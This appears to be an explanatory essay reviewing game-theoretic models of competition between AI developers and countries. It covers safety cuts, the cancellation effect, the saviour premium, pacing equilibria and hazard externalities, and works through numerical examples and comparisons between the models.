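A developer may gain far more from success than an ordinary citizen who faces the same risk of death. Suppose success would triple the value of his life but improve hers by only a tenth. Judged by expected value, he should accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, while she should accept at most 9 per cent. If the actual risk is 20 per cent, the gamble raises the expected value of his life from 1 to 2.4 and lowers hers from 1 to 0.88. His willingness to take the risk is therefore no evidence that she should.

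Agreement among all developers would not solve this either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a common rule that sets every AI company's research speed. He notes that even this rule maximises only what the companies have at stake and leaves out everyone else's losses.

Fear for one's own life also leaves out people who don't exist yet. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now. In a note to the forum version, he warns that it omits other important factors, including the perspective that gives weight to all possible future generations.

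The best reply is that waiting also imposes deaths on people who haven't agreed to wait. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which superintelligence might prevent. A patient who will die next year hasn't consented to a ten-year delay. If developers may not build superintelligence without everyone's consent, then by the same standard nobody may stop them without it. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients without consent when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest.

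This reply defeats a demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that one developer may decide alone. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient without consent because she can't ask him, whereas governments have ways of consulting humanity. Many people also think causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, although some philosophers reject that distinction.

If superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths at once, delaying it by a year for debates and votes would mean about 62 million more deaths. But each percentage point of extinction risk represents about 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it also gave researchers time to lower the risk by 0.8 of a percentage point.

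## Why a danger common to all racers may not slow the race

Unlike a lone developer, a developer with rivals could hold back and still die, because a rival might build the dangerous AI anyway. Fear for his own life gives him a reason to want everyone to stop, but it may not give him a reason to stop first.

Researchers have studied this problem with game theory. They agree that rivals who share a danger can still race towards it, but they disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would make them more careful.

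### Cutting safety to finish first

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

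A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its **enmity**, or how bad it finds a rival's victory compared with a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a team finds a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. A team that didn't hate its rivals would still have high enmity if it would lose its whole business to the winner or feared living under the winner's rule.

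Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when AI groups knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. In the Nash equilibrium, all teams choose the same safety level and the probability of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. To see why, suppose both teams start with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning and no chance of causing a disaster. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Victory is worth 1 and defeat nothing, so this is a gain of about 0.01. The team also adds a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005.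 The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival does the same.

As safety falls, winning is worth less because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain from a further cut equals the loss, so both teams stop there. Each team then has a 0.5 chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 0.5 chance of working, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had kept complete safety, it would have been 0.5.

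With five teams, the probability of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Each team would win only one race in five, so a cut in safety rarely loses it a victory it would otherwise have had. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the probability falls to zero, because winning is worth only 0.5 more than losing and the first small cut no longer benefits a team. This enmity is the borderline, and at 0.6 the probability is already 17 per cent.

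Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when *μ* is 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

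When the teams know everything about one another, the danger depends on how close the top two are in capability. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.1 higher than the second team's, enmity is 1, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. The second team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, which gives it nearly a 20 per cent chance of a working AI instead of certain defeat. To keep its lead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1, where the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions. A leader with an advantage of 0.5 could keep its safety level at 0.5.

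Enmity measures how much worse losing is than winning, so sharing the prize reduces it. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If two teams with an enmity of 1 each pledged half their profits, and valued money given to those causes at 60 per cent of money kept, their effective enmity would fall to 0.625. If nobody knew any team's capability, the probability of disaster would then fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

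### The cancellation effect

Armstrong's teams decide how careful to be. Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, studies a later decision in a paper released in 2025 and revised in May 2026. Two players each have an AI ready to deploy, and one of them will go first. He mainly has the United States and China in mind, but his calculation can also apply to two companies.

The AI is worth *V* if it works as its developer intended, which happens with probability *π*. If it doesn't, the catastrophe costs each player *D*. The leader, who deploys first, also pays a cost *I*. The follower gets a share *S* of the AI's value. The expected results are:

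- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it drops out when the player subtracts one payoff from the other to choose between them. Tan calls this the **cancellation effect**.

Suppose *V* is 10, *I* is 1, *D* is 100, *π* is 0.8 and the follower gets no share. The expected loss from catastrophe is 20 for both players. Leading is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, following is worth −20, and if nobody deploys, both players get 0. Each player would prefer that nobody deployed, but if someone is going to, each would rather lead than follow, by a margin of 7. If *D* doubles to 200, leading is worth −33 and following −40, so the margin is still 7.

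Tan derives two thresholds for *V* from this. A player prefers leading to following if *V* is above

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

which is 1.25 with these numbers. But leading is better than nothing happening at all only if *V* is above

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*),

which is 26.25. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. When *D* doubles, the first threshold stays at 1.25 and the second rises to 51.25, so a worse catastrophe makes the region wider. (Tan's proof that the region exists also includes a condition that does not follow from these thresholds. If the follower gets nothing, the region exists whenever *D* is above zero and the AI is less than perfectly safe.)

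Tan concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, and that even a smaller accident would not slow the race unless it changed the players' incentives. His proposals therefore include a liability that only the leader would pay. He adds that with more than two players, the loss from a catastrophe still cancels out when any two of them are compared.

The result is correct for the decision Tan describes, but that decision is narrow. In his model, *π* rises with the time spent on safety research, but he compares leading and following at the same moment. A player therefore can't take into account the extra safety both would gain by waiting another year.

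In Armstrong's model, a worse catastrophe makes teams more careful. If victory is worth 10, defeat 0 and catastrophe −100, defeat is 10 worse than victory and catastrophe is 110 worse, so enmity, the ratio of the two, is about 0.09. With a *μ* of 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, it would take at least twelve teams to produce any risk, or more than twenty if catastrophe were worth −200.

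The models differ because their players control different things. In Armstrong's model, a team that cuts safety to gain a little speed makes a disaster more likely, so a larger disaster gives it more reason not to cut. Tan's leader cannot change the chance of disaster, because he expects the rival to deploy an equally dangerous AI if he doesn't. Real developers probably face both kinds of choice. The cancellation effect applies better to the last days before a launch, when a rival has a similar system ready, than to years of decisions about how much testing to do.

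### When only the careless suffer

The cancellation effect depends on a catastrophe that harms careful and careless teams equally. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) assume instead that a disaster wipes out only the gains of the team that took the risk. They argue that the risks of AI applications fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively.

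In this model, a team either always takes precautions or never does, and teams tend to copy whichever teams are doing well. A careless team works faster, so it wins the whole prize against a careful one, while two equally fast teams share it. Suppose carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is far larger than anything the teams earn along the way.

Careful development spreads if a careless team has more than a 78 per cent chance of disaster. Below that, carelessness spreads. If the chance is below 33 per cent, the teams are better off overall for working faster, but between 33 and 78 per cent they would all do better if they were careful. So even a danger that falls entirely on the team that creates it may not restrain that team until disaster is very likely, because taking precautions means losing the prize to a careless rival.

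Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) use the same basic payoffs in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, but they let a few teams compete with many others while most teams have only a few competitors. Carelessness then becomes less common in almost all the conditions they simulate. They suggest that regulators might influence the whole industry by focusing on its best-connected members.

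In Tan's model, the size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters. The leader enjoys the prize only if the AI works, so a player with a *V* of 10 and an *I* of 1 would rather follow than lead if the chance of catastrophe were above 90 per cent. That player would be deterred by the likely loss of the prize, and would be deterred just as strongly if the catastrophe killed nobody.

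*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 300 people raced in pairs and the danger was purely private. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round. Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent and found no significant difference in unsafe choices between 60 and 90.

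Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they need confirming. If they hold up, what a rival does may influence a developer more than how much danger he personally faces.

### The saviour premium

Tan's basic calculation gives both players equally safe systems. He then considers a developer who believes that his own AI is more likely to work as intended than his rival's. For this developer, leading is better than following by

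*π*(self)*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*(self) − *π*(rival)),

if the follower gets no share of the prize. Tan calls the last term the **saviour premium**. It is the harm the developer expects to prevent by deploying before someone less careful.

Suppose he thinks his own system has an 80 per cent chance of working and his rival's has a 60 per cent chance, with the other numbers as before. Leading is still worth −13, but following is now worth −40, because the rival's AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 100. The margin in favour of leading grows from 7 to 27. If the loss, *D*, is 200, the margin is 47.

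The catastrophe therefore no longer cancels out, but it pushes the developer in the wrong direction. If he believes he is safer than his rivals, then the worse he thinks the catastrophe would be, the more he wants to deploy first. He would do so even if the AI were worth nothing to him, because he would lose 21 by leading and 40 by following. If *D* were 10,000, a safety advantage of one percentage point would be worth 100 to him, ten times the value of the prize.

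This reasoning is sound if the developer is right that his system is safer and that the rival will deploy. But each developer can believe that his own system is safer, and at least one must be wrong. If both systems have a 60 per cent chance of working, a developer who calculates an expected loss of 13 from leading actually faces one of 35. Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when any one of several people can act on behalf of everyone. Even if most of them judge the risk correctly, the person who most underestimates it may go ahead.

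Tan finds this kind of reasoning among the heads of AI companies. By his account, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must work at the frontier to influence safety standards across the industry. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, whose systems he considered misaligned. Sam Altman has defended OpenAI's strategy by arguing that AI led by democratic America is the only protection against authoritarian alternatives.

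Only some of these arguments match the saviour premium. Musk's comes closest, since it concerns the safety of his rivals' systems. Amodei's argument, as Tan describes it, requires Anthropic to have systems about as capable as its rivals', but not necessarily to deploy a dangerous one first. Altman's argument is mostly about who would control a working AI. In Armstrong's terms, this is enmity, and it would apply even if the authoritarian country's AI were just as safe as the American one.

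A company that wanted only profit could give the same justifications, so they are weak evidence of fear. A better test would be whether the company slowed down when its rivals credibly offered to do the same. A developer that races only because of the saviour premium would welcome the offer, since it is trying to prevent a less careful rival from going first.

### "If we stop, others will not"

People in debates about AI often argue that stopping is pointless because others will continue. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that in this race "there is no pause button". Some people make the argument by pointing to China, or to whichever American company seems most reckless.

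Tan's model assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable when the perceived costs of accelerating exceed the advantage of going first. Tan replies that this paper models the choice before the race begins. The follower's result of −20 in his model depends on his assumption, because it describes a world in which someone has deployed.

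Suppose instead that if one developer holds back, his rival also does so with probability *q*. Tan does not work out this case, so the following extends his model. If the developer goes first, he gets −13 as before. If he holds back, he gets 0 when the rival does the same and −20 when the rival deploys.

| | Rival would hold back too | Rival would deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer deploys first | −13 | −13 |
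| Developer holds back | 0 | −20 |

The expected result of holding back is −20 × (1 − *q*). This is better than −13 if *q* is above 0.35. In general, with no share for the follower, restraint pays if

*q* > (*πV* − *I*) / ((1 − *π*)*D*).

The top of the fraction is what the developer gives up by not leading, and the bottom is the expected loss he avoids if the rival also holds back. *D* appears only at the bottom, so a worse catastrophe lowers the trust he needs. If *D* doubles to 200, he should hold back if *q* is above 0.175. At a *q* of 0.25, he would deploy if *D* were 100, because leading would be worth −13 and holding back −15. If *D* were 200, he would hold back, because leading would be worth −33 and holding back −30.

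A larger shared catastrophe therefore encourages restraint whenever there is some chance that the rival will reciprocate. Tan's result is the special case in which *q* is zero. If the rival is certain to reciprocate, the developer should hold back whenever he expects deployment to leave him worse off than if nobody deployed, which with these numbers means when *D* is above 35. If *D* were 30, leading would be worth +1, and he would deploy even if he trusted his rival completely.

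The calculation also assumes that a developer who races is sure to come first. If both race and each has an even chance of leading, racing is worth only −16.5 on average. A developer who expects his rival to race whenever he does should then hold back if *q* is above 0.175, half the earlier figure, because he gives up only an even chance of the prize.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a closely related argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, like the owners burning dirty fuel in the smog valley. The post points out that there is no catastrophe if nobody builds superintelligence, so someone who fears the catastrophe enough would rather not build it if the other side doesn't either. They would still race against a rival certain to build it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together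 but can each catch a hare alone.

The race is a stag hunt only if catastrophe is likely enough, given how bad it would be compared with the value of winning. The probability must exceed 50 per cent if catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, 10 per cent if it would be nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race between countries a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, though, it is rational to race against a rival one doesn't trust, and the post concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

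### Why nuclear deterrence looks different

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union shared a danger that could have killed most of their people, and neither attacked the other with nuclear weapons. Tan argues that this offers little comfort about AI. In his nuclear model, one side considers a first strike, which has a probability *π* of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If it doesn't strike, peace continues, which is worth 0. Striking pays only if the value of victory is above

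(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

With the numbers used for AI, that threshold is 26.25, and it rises to 51.25 if *D* doubles. If the enemy's weapons are protected well enough that a strike has only a 10 per cent chance of success, the threshold is 910. A worse catastrophe does deter here, because a country can avoid it by waiting.

In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, Tan writes that Washington and Beijing both understand that advanced AI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. He thinks the winner of the AI race would dominate the loser completely, so the loser could not retaliate as a country with nuclear submarines can. The race therefore lacks the threat of retaliation that makes it safe to wait in a nuclear standoff.

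But the nuclear threshold is the same as Tan's second threshold for AI when the follower gets no share. The two cases differ only in what happens to the player who waits. Tan assumes that a country that doesn't launch its missiles will be left in peace, and that a developer who doesn't deploy will suffer the consequences of someone else's AI. A government that was sure that an enemy was about to attack would face the same choice as Tan's developer, and fear of the war would not stop it from striking first.

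Even without the threat of retaliation, a rival may hold back if he believes that his own AI might kill him. But each side has to be confident that the other sees the danger this way. A developer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent may face a rival who puts it at 1 per cent. With a *V* of 10 and a *D* of 100, that rival expects to gain 7.9 by deploying and will go ahead whether or not anyone else holds back.

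### Several rivals, and the effect of pressure

Trust also becomes harder as the number of rivals grows, because any one of them can cause the catastrophe by deploying. If each rival independently holds back with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all of them do so is 0.64 with two rivals, 0.41 with four and 0.33 with five. A developer who needs *q* to be at least 0.35 should hold back against four such rivals but not five. If *D* were 200, he should hold back against up to seven.

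Assuming that companies decide independently is probably too pessimistic. Companies watch one another, and one that saw three competitors slow down might be more willing to do the same. Some rivals may also be so far behind that they couldn't deploy anything dangerous for years. But if even one developer is certain to go ahead, *q* is zero, however cautious the others are.

Even then, holding back may still help, because others may continue less recklessly. In Armstrong's model with full information, the leader cuts safety because a rival is close behind, and takes more precautions when the gap is larger. A developer who drops back could therefore make the winner more careful.

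A further extension of Tan's model, using his numbers, illustrates how much this might matter. Suppose a rival's AI has an 80 per cent chance of working if he hurries and a 90 per cent chance if he doesn't. A developer who lets him go first without hurrying expects to lose 10 instead of 20, less than the 13 he would expect to lose by leading. With a *D* of 100, following is better if it raises the rival's chance of success by more than seven percentage points. With a *D* of 200, the threshold falls to 3.5 points. This is the saviour premium in reverse, and it gives a frightened developer a selfish reason to slow down even if he is sure that his rival won't.

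However, the rival might use the extra time to extend his lead rather than improve safety, or he might not notice that the pressure had eased. Nobody has good measurements of how much safety a leading company would gain if its closest competitor slowed down.

It is also uncertain how likely the rivals are to reciprocate, but there is some recent evidence. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. They also note an obstacle to slowing down, which is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it does.

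Such statements are easy to make, and a company could make one hoping that only its competitors would act on it. But a developer doesn't need to be certain about his rivals to have a selfish reason to hold back. With the original numbers, someone who had put *q* at 0.3 would only have to raise it to 0.36 to have that reason.

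## When a common danger can lead rivals to slow down together

A developer needs a good deal of trust to slow down if he must decide once, without knowing whether his rivals will do the same. He needs less if he can see how fast they are moving and speed up again if they don't slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, included both cases in their September 2026 model, which they built to find out when companies that care only about profit would slow AI development to a safe speed without a government making them do it.

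### Two companies that can see each other

In the model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The **capability frontier** is the capability of the more advanced of their two systems. A **safety threshold**, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and its yearly rate, called the hazard, may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever was ahead.

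A company's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate *β* as its rival's capability rises. The companies can race or pace. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *α* is 1, *β* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.5. Each company's profit then grows by about 20 per cent a year if both race and about 10 per cent if both pace. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth a year but brings a yearly chance of losing everything. Both companies do better by racing if that chance is 5 per cent and by pacing if it is 15 per cent.

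The general rule comes from comparing two sums. A profit of 1 a year that grows at a rate *q* is worth 1/(*r* − *q*) today to a company that discounts the future at a rate *r*. Pacing together is therefore worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

A constant hazard *λ* works like extra discounting, because the company collects next year's profit only if no disaster happens first. Racing together is worth

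1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). With a discount rate of 25 per cent and a hazard of 15 per cent, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit and racing is worth 5. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the growing one does.

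Pacing can be better for both companies and still not happen. The table gives the three cases.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 10% a year | Only racing |
| Between that and (1 − *g*)*α* | 10% to 50% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 50% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

When the hazard is low, an agreement to slow down would not last. Either company could break it, race forever, and earn at least as much as if both had raced, because having a slower rival can only raise a company's earnings.

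In the middle range, both companies prefer to slow down together, but neither can make that happen alone. If they are level and one keeps racing, it sets the frontier, so the other loses profit by slowing down without reducing the danger.

A company that is slightly ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because it sets the frontier. Suppose it is at the safety threshold and paces for a tenth of a year while its rival races. It avoids a tenth of a year's hazard but gives up 0.05 units of capability, which lowers its later profits by about 5 per cent. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 50 per cent a year, the upper limit in the table.

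The upper limit is five times the lower one because slowing alone costs a company far more than slowing together with its rival. When both slow down, each gets back most of what it loses, since its rival's progress no longer reduces its profits.

### How pacing holds

In the middle range, the threat of a permanent race keeps both companies pacing. If either speeds up, both race from then on. A company that breaks the agreement gains no lead, because its rival sees this and responds at once. In the example, it would get 5 years' worth of profit instead of 6.7. The threat is credible because racing is each company's best response once the other races.

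Fudenberg and Koh also describe a more forgiving arrangement, in which a company that has fallen behind races to catch up while the leader decides when to pause and let it. If both companies are level and somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but only if the wait is short enough, since existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime and profits stop growing. With a hazard of 15 per cent, the two companies in the example would wait up to about 15 months, and would race on if safety research needed longer. Two companies that could have paced from the start may therefore be unable to return to pacing once they are too far above the threshold.

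Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, pacing becomes the better choice at a hazard of 5 per cent instead of 10. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion through its cancellation effect. Tan argues that the race can stop only if the companies bear the loss from ruin privately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the loss is entirely shared and can still stop the race. Tan's developer takes his rival's launch for granted and chooses only who goes first, so his loss from a catastrophe is the same either way. Fudenberg and Koh's companies influence the danger through their own speed, and they influence each other's speed. A company in their model that slows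 down and gets no response can also speed up again, having fallen only slightly behind, whereas Tan's leader can't take back a launch.

Tan's effect does reappear in the middle range if a company expects its rival to race whatever it does.

The managers in this model don't need to fear for anyone's life, including their own. They lose only their profits in a disaster, which is an indirect return in Beck's sense. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted some of the harm to society. Fear of dying should have the same effect, because it makes a disaster worse for the people who choose the speed.

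### What rivals can't see

AI companies often have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model as a fixed delay before a new system becomes visible and begins to earn money and cause danger. A company can then race in secret during the delay and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out.

In the example, when the hazard is 15 per cent, pacing holds with a delay of up to about nine months. When the hazard is 11 per cent, which is barely enough to make pacing worthwhile, the longest workable delay is about two months. Pacing holds with any delay if the hazard is above the upper limit of 50 per cent, and fails even with full openness if the hazard is below the lower limit.

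A company may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased systems, because its rival can then keep pacing without fear of a surprise. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an "embedded evaluator" could do this. They give the example of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, working inside a company and tracking its research.

The inspectors would have to report quickly and accurately, though, and the rival would have to believe them. The model also assumes that everyone can see the safety threshold and agrees on where it is. But companies disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and one that believes it is still below the threshold would see no reason to slow down.

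### When two countries face a coordination problem

Abraham and colleagues, at the American research organisation RAND, use a simpler model for the race between countries. Each country chooses either careful or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

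If the other country is careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also reduces that payoff by *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to be careful and also for both to accelerate.

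Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is 2. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is 3, the results for one country are as follows.

| | Other country is careful | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerates | 5 | 3 |

Neither country now wants to be the first to accelerate, but each would rather accelerate than be the only one holding back. Raising *c* to 30 would not change this, because a country whose rival accelerates bears *c* anyway. A greater danger therefore removes the incentive to start the race but gives neither country a reason to slow down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough danger does give the leader a reason to slow down alone, because doing so can lower the hazard. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two accelerating countries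 created more danger than one.

They also let the game run for many rounds, with a chance *p* in each round that nobody builds artificial general intelligence. Meanwhile the countries earn something from ordinary AI. If each country commits to one speed throughout, careful development is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is what a country earns per round when both are careful and *F* is what it would earn by accelerating alone. Take the case in which *c* is 1, so that a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of a breakthrough is 10 per cent a round, careful development has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn a full 1 more. Countries in this position would find it harder to cooperate as they came to believe the breakthrough was near. (Abraham and colleagues keep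 *p* constant but mention that it might change as technology advances.)

The model assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need a shared assessment of the danger and ways to verify each other's commitments, because in all their games a country accelerates if it thinks its rival will. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise finds that cooperation could become possible in its model once risks such as misuse and misalignment build up.

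### What a common rule would change

Gan estimates how much faster companies go when they compete than when one rule sets their speed. He studies the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win.

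When the three companies race, each spends half its computing power on this research and the period lasts 18 months. Under the common rule that is best for the three together, it lasts 69 months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent, because safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive.

Gan attributes the difference to two forces. The first is competition for the prize. A company that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, but if all three sped up equally, nobody's odds would change. The second is the **hazard externality**, the danger that one company's speed adds for the others, which that company does not count. With three companies, each counts only a third of the danger it adds.

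Gan then calculates what the companies would do without one or both of the forces. The second column gives the reduction in accumulated hazard that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay.

| Forces at work | Reduction needed per month | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
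| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Each force's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap and leaves 9 per cent to the hazard externality. Removing the hazard externality first closes 61 per cent and leaves 39 per cent to the contest. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap and the hazard externality for 35 per cent.

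The order matters because the forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same private gain, including the gain from beating its rivals.

The second row of the table is directly relevant to the boomerang effect because it assumes each company counts all the danger its own research adds, as if all of it came back to the company. This would cut the probability of catastrophe by more than half, but a one in three chance would remain because each company would still want to arrive before the others.

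If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 per cent when he removes it second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger share of the gap. At that level of danger, getting companies to bear the full cost of the risks they create would do more good than weakening their contest.

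These figures are illustrative, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates of the real risk. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and he fitted the strength of the contest to match. The other forces in the model are too weak to explain such fast racing, so the contest had to account for most of it. The fit fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent.

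### One company slowing down alone

If only one of Gan's three companies adopts the common rule's speed, its rivals cut the share they spend on capability only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. By Gan's formulas, the company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty.

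A drop of 18 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe is still large, and someone who feared for his life might give up the prize to get it. Gan's companies care only about their commercial stake, so they don't find that trade worthwhile.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the paper finds that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off.

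In Gan's model, if one company shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down too when the prize is large compared with what each company keeps anyway, and speed up when it is small. His main example is exactly on the borderline, so a little restraint by one company has no effect on its rivals, though a lot of restraint does.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt a common speed would not hold, since each company would gain by breaking it. But the companies in his model choose one speed for the whole period and can't punish a rival that cheats, which he lists as a limitation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish cheating, so a pledge may hold even without legal force. Which model fits real companies better depends largely on how soon they would notice that a rival had sped up.

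In principle, companies could remove both forces by publishing every capability finding immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would advance a frontier they all shared. In Gan's model, they would slow to the same speed as under the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### How the number of competitors matters

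Fudenberg and Koh model only two companies. Gan finds that the race gets faster as more companies join. With two companies, the period takes about 28 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four, it takes less than 15 months and the probability is 81 per cent. Each new company gives the others one more rival whose chance of winning the prize they can take, and each company takes into account a smaller share of the danger.

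Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates, from one company to five.

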